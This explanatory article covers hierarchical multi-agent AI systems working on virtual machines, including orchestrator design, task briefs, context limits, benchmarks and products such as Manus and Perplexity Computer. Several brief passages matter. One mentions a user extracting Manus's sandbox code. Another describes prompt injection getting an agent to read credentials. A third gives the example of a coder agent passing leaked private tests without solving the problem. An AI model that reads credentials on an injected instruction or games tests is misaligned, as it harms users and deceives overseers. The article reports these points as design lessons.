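# Hierarchical multi-agent systems that run tasks on their own virtual machines

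## What is a hierarchical multi-agent system that works on its own virtual machine?

A hierarchical multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task under the direction of a lead agent. The lead agent, or orchestrator, divides the task among the other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. In some general-purpose products built this way, the agents browse the web, run code and store files on virtual machines, which are simulated computers in a data centre, instead of on the user's own computer. Examples are Manus, from the start-up Butterfly Effect, and Perplexity Computer, from the AI search company Perplexity. The user can type a request, close their laptop and come back later to a finished report, spreadsheet or website.

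### One request, from prompt to file

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet of the twenty most visited museums in Europe, with the ticket price, opening hours and weekly closing day of each. The request goes to a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The model can consider only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. The window has to hold everything relevant to the next step: the request, the model's notes so far, and the text of the web pages it has opened.

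A large language model (LLM) produces only text, so it cannot open a web page directly. It can write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a search engine, a browser or a program that runs code) and gives the input for it. Software around the model, called the harness, detects the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context window. The model reads the result and writes the next call. A model that works this way is an agent. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

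A single agent would go through the museums one after another. In a hierarchical system, the agent that receives the request becomes the orchestrator. It probably starts with a search of its own, because it needs a list of museums before ticket prices can be looked up. It then writes twenty task briefs, each with a goal, some background, the permitted tools, the limits of the task and the answer's format. For each brief, the harness starts a subagent, which is another run of a model with its own loop and its own, almost empty, context window. The subagent for the Prado may read six web pages and a PDF price list. It sends back one line with three values and their sources, and the orchestrator usually receives that line without the pages the subagent read.

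These agents work on virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system but shares physical hardware with other virtual machines. An agent can use it much as a person uses a desktop computer, to open a browser, save a file, install a program or run a script. Once the twenty lines have arrived, the orchestrator writes a short program on its machine, runs it to produce the spreadsheet, opens the file to check it and offers it for download. The user's laptop only sends the request and receives the file.

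### The two limits that the design addresses

One agent could complete the museum task, given time. Designers add subagents to relieve two limits, the first of which is that a single agent works sequentially. It takes a step, waits for the result, and then takes the next step. At three minutes per museum, twenty museums take an hour. Twenty subagents that start together need about as long as the slowest of them, plus the time to divide the task and combine the answers. This works only when the parts do not depend on one another. *Wide Research*, Manus' October 2025 account of its feature for parallel work, advises customers against using it for tasks in which each step depends heavily on the one before, or for fewer than ten items, where a single agent costs less.

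The other limit is the finite context window. When a single agent reaches the tenth museum, the window still contains the pages about the first nine, along with the request, the column headings and the agent's notes. Manus claims that quality starts to decline at about the sixth item, and that from about the ninth the model fills in plausible entries without looking anything up. The company gives no measurements for these thresholds and sells a product meant to solve the problem, so the figures should be read as a vendor's unverified claims. The limit itself is real, however. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory because the harness cuts off a context that grows beyond 200,000 tokens.

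An alternative to subagents is a larger context window, and some recent models accept a million tokens. Manus objects that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end, and that long contexts are expensive to process. The company writes that the cost rises exponentially, but in the standard design of language models the most demanding part of the computation grows with the square of the length, which is much slower. Subagents avoid these problems by starting each item with a fresh window. Anthropic describes the benefit as compression, since each subagent passes on much less than it reads.

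### Three separate choices

A designer can decide independently how many agents a system has, who directs them, and where they work, but descriptions of these products tend to conflate these decisions.

An agent can have its own virtual machine without being a multi-agent system. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal on its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a single model that chooses among these tools, with no orchestrator or subagents.

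Agents can also work as a team without a hierarchy. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a peer-to-peer alternative in which each agent decides which agent should take control next. It cites earlier research on multiagent debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no copy in charge. In Manus's Wide Research, by contrast, subagents do not message each other, and everything passes through the main controller.

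A hierarchy can also run on the user's own computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally works in a terminal on the developer's machine. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) examined how it works and reports that it passes certain research tasks about code to a "sub-agent" through a tool call. The same program therefore counts as one agent or as a hierarchy, depending on whether it delegates a given task.

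| | On the user's computer | On a remote machine |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Claude Code, on a task it does not delegate | ChatGPT agent (2025) |
| Hierarchy | Claude Code with subagents; Magentic-One, if a developer installs it locally | Manus Wide Research; Perplexity Computer |
| Peers | Multiagent debate, a laboratory procedure that can run in either place | Multiagent debate |

The choice of machine has become a selling point. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, often runs on a separate computer in the user's home or office, such as a Mac mini, with deep access to files and settings. In an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, who was promoting a competing cloud product, compared that approach to malware because it can so easily damage data or expose sensitive information.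 The main difference is that a remote agent starts without the user's files and passwords and can reach only what the user uploads or connects.

### From Magentic-One to the products of 2026

Microsoft Research released Magentic-One as open-source software in November 2024. Its orchestrator directs four other agents: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which contains no language model, runs them. The orchestrator keeps a task ledger of known facts, facts still to look up, educated guesses and a plan. It also keeps a progress ledger, in which it answers five questions before every step: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. If the team stalls too often, the orchestrator rewrites the plan and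 all the agents start again with cleared contexts.

Magentic-One's hierarchy is meant to simplify each decision. The orchestrator chooses between browsing and coding, and the agent it picks then chooses among a few specific actions, such as clicking or scrolling. The agents act one at a time, so the hierarchy does not make the work parallel. Using 2024 models, the system correctly answered 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, while people answered 92%. Fourney and colleagues estimated that a task might cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. They ran every task in containers, which are isolated sets of processes that share the core of the host's operating system. Containers use fewer resources than virtual machines but are less strictly isolated.

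Manus followed in March 2025 as a commercial service that gives every task a cloud computer. That June, Anthropic described Research, a feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the inquiry and starts three to five subagents in parallel, which search the web and the user's connected sources. The lead agent waits for all of them to finish, decides whether to start more, and finally passes the findings to a separate agent that adds the citations. Research is therefore a hierarchical multi-agent system, but Anthropic's account focuses on search rather than on giving each subagent its own computer.

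ChatGPT agent, released a month later, had its own virtual computer but no hierarchy of agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, lists its tools as a remote visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI has since marked the ChatGPT agent launch post as outdated and refers readers to newer products.

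Agent Swarm, a feature of the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Perplexity Computer both appeared in early 2026. The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity introduces Perplexity Computer* (2026) reproduces Perplexity's announcement of 25 February. According to Neowin's *Perplexity Computer unifies different AI capabilities into a single system*, the product breaks a request into tasks and subtasks and starts subagents for them, and Perplexity says that each task has an isolated environment with its own file system and browser. The orchestrator both divides the work and decides which company's model does each part. Unusually, the system drew on 19 models at launch, several of them from competing companies. Goldman lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for orchestration and coding, Google's Gemini for deep research, xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 for recall over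 long contexts.

In July 2026 Perplexity replaced the infrastructure its agents run on. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) reports that every task now runs in a very small virtual machine, which the system can pause, resume or copy into several branches. A user can leave a task half done and resume it up to a week later. Perplexity said it had created more than 1.25 million of these environments in a single week, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. SiliconANGLE groups the product with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. With all three, the customer states a goal and leaves the steps to the software, but this similarity doesn't show that all three use subagents or keep the work off the user's computer.

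### Manus

Manus did more than any other product to make this design familiar, but sources on how it is built vary widely in reliability. The company wrote in January 2026 that it gives each task an isolated virtual machine in the cloud, with networking, a file system, a browser and software tools, and that the agent may change anything on it, including system files. heise online's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox* supports part of this description. Its testers watched the agent test code and install software in an environment running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

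There is less evidence about the agents themselves. In March 2025 a user of the social network X asked Manus for the code that ran inside its sandbox, and received it. *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open source technology* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that he concluded the product used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model with 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. Manus' chief researcher, Yichao Ji, then confirmed the basic architecture. He explained that users communicate only with an executor agent, which cannot see the inner details of a planner agent, a knowledge agent or the other components. heise online published a similar list of modules but obtained it by asking Manus, and language models' descriptions of how they are built are unreliable.

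The planner's role is less clear. Tizkova (2025), in *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, says that it broke each request into a sequence of subtasks, which executor agents carried out. Tizkova works for E2B, the company that supplies the sandbox technology, and was writing to promote it. ZenML's *Building an AI Agent Platform with Cloud Based Virtual Machines*, a summary of a talk about Manus, describes a planner that reasoned before every tool call about which tool to use. The system then inserted that reasoning into the context. Manus added this step because Claude did not yet have a built-in extended reasoning mode. The two accounts may describe different components, or the same component at different times.

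Manus launched with a planner and executors, but Wide Research divides its work differently. Manus' *Introducing Wide Research* announced a move away from fixed roles such as manager, coder or designer to subagents that are each a complete, general-purpose copy of Manus. Manus said in October 2025 that each copy has its own virtual machine, the full set of tools, an internet connection and an empty context window. VentureBeat's *You’ve heard of AI deep research tools* describes dozens or even hundreds of subagents working on one request.

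Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion, but the Chinese authorities blocked the deal on national security grounds in the spring of 2026. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

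Manus said that, because of the separation, it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) adds that those users had until 23 August to copy it. An agent on a remote machine leaves its files with the vendor, so they remain available only as long as the vendor is able and legally permitted to keep them.

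## How does an orchestrator divide a task and combine the results?

An orchestrator makes a plan, writes task briefs, starts subagents, reads their reports, and then either starts more subagents or writes the answer. Developers differ over how much of this cycle to fix in advance and how much to leave to the model. Anthropic has published a fairly full description of how its Research feature carries out the cycle, with figures from the company's own tests.

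### The cycle in Anthropic's Research system

In Anthropic's example, the lead agent receives a question about companies that were building AI agents in 2025. It first reasons in writing, using Claude's extended thinking mode, to decide which tools suit the question, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. In Anthropic's tests, extended thinking made agents more efficient and better at following instructions.

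The lead agent then saves the plan outside its context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes the same technique in other settings, such as a Claude model playing the video game Pokémon. The model kept written tallies and maps over thousands of steps and used its notes to continue after each context reset.

With the plan saved, the lead agent writes the briefs and starts the first batch of subagents. Each subagent searches, reads the results, briefly notes what is still missing, and searches again. Anthropic prompts it to start with short, broad queries because agents tended to open with long, specific ones. Each subagent makes three or more tool calls at a time. Running the subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with early agents that ran one search after another.

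Once every subagent has reported, the lead agent combines the findings and judges whether they answer the question. If they don't, it revises the plan or starts more subagents. In early versions, some agents kept searching when they already had enough information, and others kept looking for sources that did not exist.

When the lead agent decides that it has enough information, the citation agent reads the draft report alongside the documents and finds the passage that supports each claim. Its job is attribution, so it can accurately cite an unreliable page. Anthropic's human testers found that early agents preferred content farms, which are sites written to rank high in search engines, to academic papers and specialists' blogs. Anthropic says that adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

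Anthropic checks factual accuracy mainly during development. It began with about twenty test questions and had a language model grade each answer for accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools. The company uses these grades to improve the prompts, but a user cannot tell from them whether a particular report is right.

### What an orchestrator can choose to do

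Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe the orchestrator's position formally. At every step it picks one action from a set that includes at least the following:

A_orch ⊇ A_env ∪ {Delegate(·), Finish(y)}

A_env stands for actions on the environment, such as running a command, opening a web page or editing code. Delegate starts a subagent, and Finish(y) ends the run with the answer y. For example, an orchestrator uses an action from A_env when it looks up a list of museums before assigning them to subagents.

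AOrchestra, the system that Ruan and colleagues built, removes that option. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish:

A_AOrchestra = {Delegate(Φ), Finish(y)}

The orchestrator learns about the outside world only from subagents' reports. This keeps raw web pages and program output out of its context window, but the orchestrator cannot open a page to check a report. It delegates one subtask at a time, so it decides how to divide the task as the run proceeds.

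The symbol Φ stands for the specification of a new subagent, which has four parts:

- the instruction, which states the current goal and what counts as success;
- the context, a selection of earlier findings that bear on this subtask;
- the tools, which are the only ones the subagent may use;
- the model that will run the subagent.

The subagent sends back a short summary of its result, any relevant files or references, and any error messages. In the experiments, the orchestrator had at most ten attempts at a task, and each subagent had at most 50 steps. Ruan and colleagues also trained a model to make these choices, and they report higher scores than several other agent systems on three benchmarks.

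### What a task brief must contain

The brief contains nearly all the information a new subagent has. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its early lead agents wrote much shorter briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

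The brief did not specify the period, the industry or how the subagents should divide the work. A better approach might be for the lead agent to assign one subagent the car industry from 2020 to 2022, another the chip manufacturers' current capacity and a third the current demand from data centres. It would also tell each subagent what the other two cover and ask for, say, five dated findings with sources. Subagents in Anthropic's system cannot coordinate with one another, so only the lead agent can prevent this kind of overlap.

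The choice of tools can also determine whether an agent succeeds. An agent that searches the web for a decision recorded only in a company's Slack messages will fail however well it searches. Agents choose tools by reading short descriptions, and a poor description can mislead every agent that reads it. Anthropic had one agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

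Giving a subagent too much background can be as harmful as giving it too little. Ruan and colleagues compared three versions of their system on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Subagents that received only an instruction got 86% right, those that inherited the orchestrator's whole context got 84%, and those that received context selected by the orchestrator got 96%. The researchers attribute the difference to bare instructions omitting clues from earlier steps and the full history burying them in irrelevant text.

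The result is weaker than it looks. The paper's breakdown of scores by difficulty fits 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, which would make the percentages 84, 84 and 92. Whether we use these percentages or the overall ones the paper reports, selected context has an advantage of four to six questions.

Selecting the right information for each subagent is difficult. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on this step. In each of its 110 scenarios, the model receives a list of roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. In one version, the model assigns the pieces to the roles, and in the other it writes the briefs. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. One piece in each scenario is a decoy, such as advice on formatting prompts, which might help the model write the briefs but is useless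 to the agents that read them.

The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 35.7%, so the skill does not simply rise with each new model. Errors went in both directions:

- **Too much:** models sent about 2.2 pieces per scenario to a role that should not have had them. This can do real damage. If a coder receives the private tests that a reviewer will use, the coder can write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem.
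- **Too little:** models often left out background that several roles needed. Depending on the role and the structure of the team, between 12% and 45% of the roles that needed this background did not get it.

Some briefs put the instruction to read a file inside that file, where the subagent would see it only after opening the file.

Sun and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves and scored the briefs without running any subagents. A superfluous sentence in a brief may do no harm in practice, and the automatic scorer can mark a good paraphrase as an omission. The test therefore measures how precisely models distribute information, but not how that precision affects the finished work.

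*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models build software agents for simulated business customers. In the benchmark's own harness, one agent interviews the customer and directs a coding subagent, which sees only the written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost between the two agents. Such small details matter because a program that expects a field named "message" may reject data that arrives under "messages". Weaker models lost more in the hand-off, and the strongest models tested did not have the problem.

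### How many subagents to start

Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. To see why its agents went wrong, the company ran them in simulations with the same prompts and tools and watched them step by step. It concluded that agents are poor judges of how much effort a question deserves, and it wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
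|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents, with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure given |

Under these rules, a comparison takes 20 to 60 tool calls, several times as many as looking up a simple fact. A complex question (the last row) uses more subagents than the three to five that the lead agent usually starts together, so it probably takes several rounds.

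The rules are advice in a prompt, and a model can misjudge a question or fail to follow them. A developer who wants a firm limit has to enforce it in the harness, as Ruan and colleagues did with their limits of ten attempts and 50 steps. Anthropic also warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the subagents behave, so a new rule about effort needs testing on the whole team.

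### What a summary saves and what it loses

Orchestrators work from summaries because the source material can be too long for one context window. Suppose a user wants to know which of sixty companies made a profit last year, and the relevant pages come to 8,000 tokens per company. The total is 480,000 tokens, more than twice what fits in a 200,000-token context window. The orchestrator therefore gives ten companies to each of six subagents. Each subagent reads 80,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report, so the orchestrator reads only 6,000 tokens of reports.

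| | Reads | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 480,000 tokens (does not fit) | – |
| Each of six subagents | 80,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Orchestrator | 6,000 tokens | The answer |

These proportions are realistic. Anthropic writes that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. The agents still read all 480,000 tokens, which must be paid for, but no single context window has to hold them all.

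An orchestrator would still have reason to divide the material if the context window were larger, because a model's recall gets worse as its context grows. Anthropic attributes this effect, known as context rot, partly to training data, which contains more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual and varies between models.

In the example, however, each company gets only about 100 tokens in the report, and three kinds of information can disappear:

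- **A qualification.** One company reports a profit of €4 million, and a footnote explains that €6 million came from the sale of its headquarters. The subagent writes "profit: €4 million". This is correct, but the orchestrator has no way of knowing that the ordinary business lost money.
- **A difference in method.** One subagent reports profit before tax and another reports profit after tax. The orchestrator puts both in the same column.
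- **A pattern across parts.** Three companies, each assigned to a different subagent, depend on the same customer. No subagent sees more than one of them, so none has a reason to mention it.

A good brief can prevent the mix-up over tax. The shared customer is harder to catch, because the orchestrator would have to suspect the pattern before it could ask about it. Anthropic similarly warns that condensing a single agent's history can remove a detail before its importance becomes clear. It advises developers to tune the summarising prompt first to keep everything relevant, and then to cut what is superfluous.

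*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to weigh the loss against the benefit. It compares an agent that starts from a summary M with one that starts from the full record H. Each gets a score G, the negative logarithm of its probability of success, so a lower score is better. The handoff tax h is the harm done by the missing information alone:

h = G_M − G_H + A

In this model, A stands for the extra failures expected because the full record is longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the full record and 85% of the time with the summary. Then G_H is 0.22 and G_M is 0.16. If A is 0.15, h is about 0.09. The summary has lost useful information, but the benefit of the shorter context outweighs that loss. When h is larger than A, the agent would do better with the full record. The model is deliberately simplified, and A is hard to know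 in practice.

Agents lose more information when they base one summary on another. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports experiments with six models from two providers, in which agents had to work out rules and hand them on. Every model lost knowledge in the hand-over. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and it disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. A hierarchy can easily produce a chain of summaries when a subagent condenses web pages into a report, the orchestrator condenses that report, and the next subagent receives the shortened version as background.

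Anthropic's system addresses this problem by letting subagents save their work as files. The subagent stores a table, a program or a full report outside the conversation and sends the orchestrator only a reference to it. Another agent can then open the original. This helps most with structured work such as code or data, and the orchestrator uses few tokens unless it opens the file. In the invented example, a file with the full figures and footnotes for all sixty companies would let the orchestrator check the €4 million, but only if something in the report prompted it to look.

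Theoretical arguments for orchestration sometimes assume that no relevant information is lost when results are combined. *Orchestra-o1* (2026), which presents a system for tasks that mix text, images and other media, offers a proof that a team of specialised agents can have an advantage over one general model. The proof applies only if the main agent combines all the evidence without such loss, and a system that works from short summaries often won't meet this condition.

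Subagents' reports are also difficult to combine because they may disagree or deserve different degrees of trust. An orchestrator could take a vote, merge structured data by fixed rules or summarize the subagents' summaries. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) examines two systems that use model-written summaries and calls the method "lossy and uncalibrated", where "uncalibrated" means that the system does not track how likely each claim is to be true. The survey found no system that explicitly modelled the uncertainty of subagents' claims, so a guess and a well-documented fact can look the same to the orchestrator.

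### Fixed roles or subagents made to order

Some developers write the subagents' roles in advance. Magentic-One works this way, and Claude Code comes with several built-in subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, most of these have a restricted set of tools, and two of them, Explore and Plan, start without the project's instruction file to keep research fast and cheap. The main agent decides when to delegate by reading a short description of each subagent. Developers can add their own roles, but the descriptions take up space in the main agent's context. Claude Code shows a warning when the descriptions of added roles exceed 15,000 tokens.

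Ruan and colleagues object to fixed roles because no list can cover every subtask in open-ended work and because people have to design each role by hand. AOrchestra therefore puts together a new combination of instruction, context, tools and model for each subtask. Manus has also given up fixed roles, though its general-purpose subagents all have the same tools.

Fixed roles can also be worth using, although Sun and colleagues point out that a team has to write and maintain every role and every rule for passing work between roles. That effort is worthwhile for a role that runs hundreds of times, and a pair of agents in which one produces and the other criticises can go through many rounds with only two prompts. People can also test a fixed role before relying on it. With subagents made to order, the orchestrator writes the prompt during the run, and the low pass rates in *PerspectiveGap*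 suggest that many models still do this badly. Fixed roles therefore look safer for work that repeats, while subagents made to order make more sense when nobody can predict the subtasks.

### Waiting for the batch, or acting on each report

Anthropic's lead agent waits until every subagent in a batch has finished. If five subagents take three minutes and the sixth takes twenty, the lead agent waits another seventeen minutes for the last one. During the wait, it cannot redirect a subagent that has misinterpreted its instructions or notify the others that one has already found the answer.

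The alternative is asynchronous dispatch, in which the orchestrator reads each report as it arrives and can start new work while other subagents are still busy. The orchestrator then has to track which subagents are working from outdated information, combine results in whatever order they arrive, and stop one agent's error from spreading to the rest. Anthropic expected in 2025 that the gains would eventually justify this added complexity.

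*Orchestra-o1* launches its subtasks asynchronously, so they run at the same time, but the orchestrator waits for all the outputs. This is faster than running the subtasks one after another, though the slowest one still delays the next decision.

Roman and Roman (2026) argue in *Orchestral AI* that synchronous software, which finishes one operation before it begins the next, makes runs reproducible and errors easier to trace. They developed a framework of this type for scientists. Their claim holds for the order in which the software carries out its operations, but the model can still act differently from one run to the next, as Anthropic found even with identical prompts.

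Failures complicate both designs. Restarting a long run is expensive, so Anthropic saves checkpoints from which an agent can resume. It also tells the agent when a tool is failing and lets it look for a workaround, which the company says works surprisingly well.

### HTN-Orchestrate: dispatch, wait or finish

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines asynchronous work with a more formal plan called a hierarchical task network, a structure from older research on automated planning. The plan is a tree with the user's task at the top and its subtasks below, and some subtasks have to wait for the results of others. *HTN-Orchestrate* gives the plan to a separate Planner and puts an orchestrator in charge of each subtask that is ready to carry out, whereas in many systems one orchestrator plans the whole task, assigns the work and combines the results.

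The Planner waits for earlier results before it plans later parts of the tree. One test question leads from a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game, through one of the supplement's authors, his children's book and his father's radio programme, to the year a radio station began broadcasting. After workers had identified the supplement and its four authors, the Planner wrote the next subtask, which was to find which of the four had written a children's book in 2015. A version of the system that planned everything in advance had to run an open search for children's authors who had also worked on games. Both versions correctly answered 1980, but the full system needed 15 workers and the version that planned in advance needed 20.

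Within each subtask, the orchestrator repeatedly chooses among three actions:

- **Dispatch:** it sends out workers when the reports do not yet give a complete and verifiable answer. Once there is a candidate answer, it has to send a verifier.
- **Wait:** it waits when the reports are insufficient, at least one worker is still busy, and there is no separate gap for another worker to fill.
- **Finish:** it stops when a verifier has confirmed a complete answer, or when no promising line of research remains. In the latter case it returns the best candidate and lists what is still unresolved.

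The workers have two fixed roles, researcher and verifier, but receive a new assignment each time. A researcher's report has to mark each condition in the question as supported, contradicted or unresolved, cite the evidence, mention conflicts between sources and give a confidence score between 0 and 1. This preserves some of the doubt that an ordinary summary leaves out, although the score is only the model's estimate. The verifier repeats searches and calculations independently, but it runs on the same model as the researcher, so it may make the same mistakes.

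Reports pass up the tree, and a parent task gets its result only after all its subtasks have returned theirs. Work inside each subtask is asynchronous, but the Planner runs subtasks in batches, waiting for the current wave to settle before it plans the next. If the plan fails, the Planner can build a new tree once, keeping the evidence found so far. It did this on 35 of 200 sampled questions, and 27 of those runs ended with the right answer.

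Deng and colleagues compared four systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ReAct and DeepSeek Harness each use one agent. Agent Team has a main agent that starts subagents in parallel, but no task tree. The first benchmark, BrowseComp, consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The others contain scientific problems that the agents had to solve without web search.

| Benchmark | Questions | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
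|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 73.93 | 80.33 | 87.28 | 89.73 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 60 | 25.00 | 31.67 | 40.00 | 43.33 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | 74.00 | 76.00 | 75.00 | 79.00 |
| SUPERChem (text only) | 256 | 65.23 | 66.80 | 68.75 | 73.44 |
| PRL-Bench | 100 | 36.13 | 39.89 | 35.81 | 46.00 |

The scores are percentages of questions answered successfully, except on PRL-Bench, where they are the average share of grading criteria met. HTN-Orchestrate scored highest on all five benchmarks. It led Agent Team by 31 questions on BrowseComp but by only two on FrontierScience-Research, and each system attempted each question only once. Apodex, which developed Agent Team, supported the study, and the main contributors did the work as interns there.

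To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed one feature at a time and repeated the 200 questions. The full system answered 184 correctly. Planning everything in advance reduced this to 181. Forbidding a second plan reduced it to 179, as did replacing each subtask's orchestrator with a single researcher. Differences of three to five questions in a single run could easily be due to chance.

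Using a single researcher per subtask reduced the number of workers and the time taken much more than it reduced accuracy. The average number of workers per question fell from 23 to about 6, and the average time fell from 58 minutes to 28. The full system also tended to use more workers on questions it got wrong, starting an average of 47, compared with 21 on those it got right.

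## What does a virtual machine give each agent?

A virtual machine gives an agent a general-purpose computer, so the agent can often write or install a tool that its developer did not supply. An agent with a fixed list of tools can do only what those tools allow. Suppose one museum in the earlier example publishes its opening hours in an old database file. A subagent that can only search the web and read pages has to leave that cell empty. A subagent with a virtual machine can download the file, install a program that opens the format and extract the hours.

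Most of this flexibility comes from the shell, a program that runs typed commands and can start any other program on the computer. The machine also has a browser, and Tizkova reports that Manus uses Chromium.

The agent can also use the file system as memory outside its context window, and it can search a long file for one line instead of reading all of it.

The virtual machine runs in a data centre, so work continues after the user disconnects. Manus normally gives each task a temporary sandbox. It closes the sandbox some time after the task is complete and keeps only the outputs, in the chat history. Manus also offers a Cloud Computer, a virtual machine that stays on around the clock and can run a bot or a script. For tasks that need files on the user's own computer, Manus recommends its desktop program.

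### Where the model runs

The language model normally runs outside the agent's virtual machine because it needs specialised processors (GPUs), while opening a browser or running a script needs only an ordinary processor. According to Oxide (2026), a company that makes cloud computing hardware for customers' own data centres, the harness also runs on an ordinary processor and exchanges messages with the model over the network.

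The harness can run on the agent's machine or outside it. Anthropic first put the harness, session records and working files of its hosted agent service in a single container. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company changed this design. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. Engineers could investigate a stuck session only by opening a shell in the container, which often held a customer's data. Code written by the model also ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who could slip an instruction into the model's context only had to get the model to read them.

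Anthropic moved the harness out and made the container one more tool, with a very simple interface:

execute(name, input) → string

The harness sends a tool name and an input, and gets text back. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new container. The new container starts from a standard recipe, so a file that existed only on the old one is probably gone. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session's log, which Anthropic stores separately, and continues from the last event.

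The change also made sessions start faster, because a session that needs no container no longer waits for one. The median time to the model's first token fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which reflects the slowest sessions, fell by more than 90%.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, divides the work in a similar way. Each of its cloud agents has a dedicated virtual machine by default, but a customer can supply the machine instead. Pertschuk explains in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* that a small program called a worker opens a connection from the customer's machine to Cursor. The worker receives tool calls, runs them and returns the results, while the model, the harness and the planning stay in Cursor's cloud. A company that supplies its own machines may still share code with Cursor, because the results may contain code and Cursor may store the agents' transcripts.

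### The life of one machine

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a sandbox starts, works and ends. The paper presents open-source software that supplies sandboxes for training and testing agents. These sandboxes are containers, but a virtual machine goes through much the same stages.

A sandbox starts from an image, a stored copy of a file system with programs already installed. When the software that manages the sandboxes receives a request naming an image, it sets limits on processor time, memory and network access, and starts the container. As the container starts, the software copies a small helper program into it, so developers can use hundreds of different images without rebuilding them to include it. Work can begin once the helper reports that it is ready.

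Suppose the agent now needs to run a script that sorts ticket prices. The harness sends the command to the helper, which runs it and returns what the script printed. If the script exceeds its time limit, the helper stops it along with every process it started. Peng and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.28 seconds per command, which would add about 14 seconds to a task with fifty commands. They also ran 1,000 sandboxes in a stress test without a failure.

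Agents spend much of their time waiting, for instance for the user to log in to a website or complete a CAPTCHA. Pausing the virtual machine during these waits saves money, but what survives a pause depends on the product. One of Oxide's examples deletes the virtual machine and keeps its disk, so the files remain but any running program stops. A snapshot of both memory and disk lets programs continue where they left off.

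Several machines can also start from the same snapshot. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* lists this use, along with starting sandboxes faster and moving them to other hardware. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator could install the software and load the data once, and the harness could then give every subagent a copy of the prepared machine.

Vendors also differ over how long they keep an idle machine:

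- Manus puts an inactive sandbox to sleep with its files intact, but may delete it after seven days of continuous sleep if the user is on the free plan.
- Docker's *Architecture*, which documents virtual machines for agents on a developer's own computer, states that they remain until the user removes them.
- Cloudflare warns that when one of its sandbox containers stops, even through inactivity, all its files disappear.

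A long task that depends on files from last week could therefore work with one product and fail with another. The harness has to copy anything important to permanent storage before the machine is deleted.

In *Orchard*, the harness can send a regular signal while it still needs a sandbox. If the signal stops, a background process deletes the sandbox, so a crashed harness doesn't leave behind hundreds of machines that keep incurring charges.

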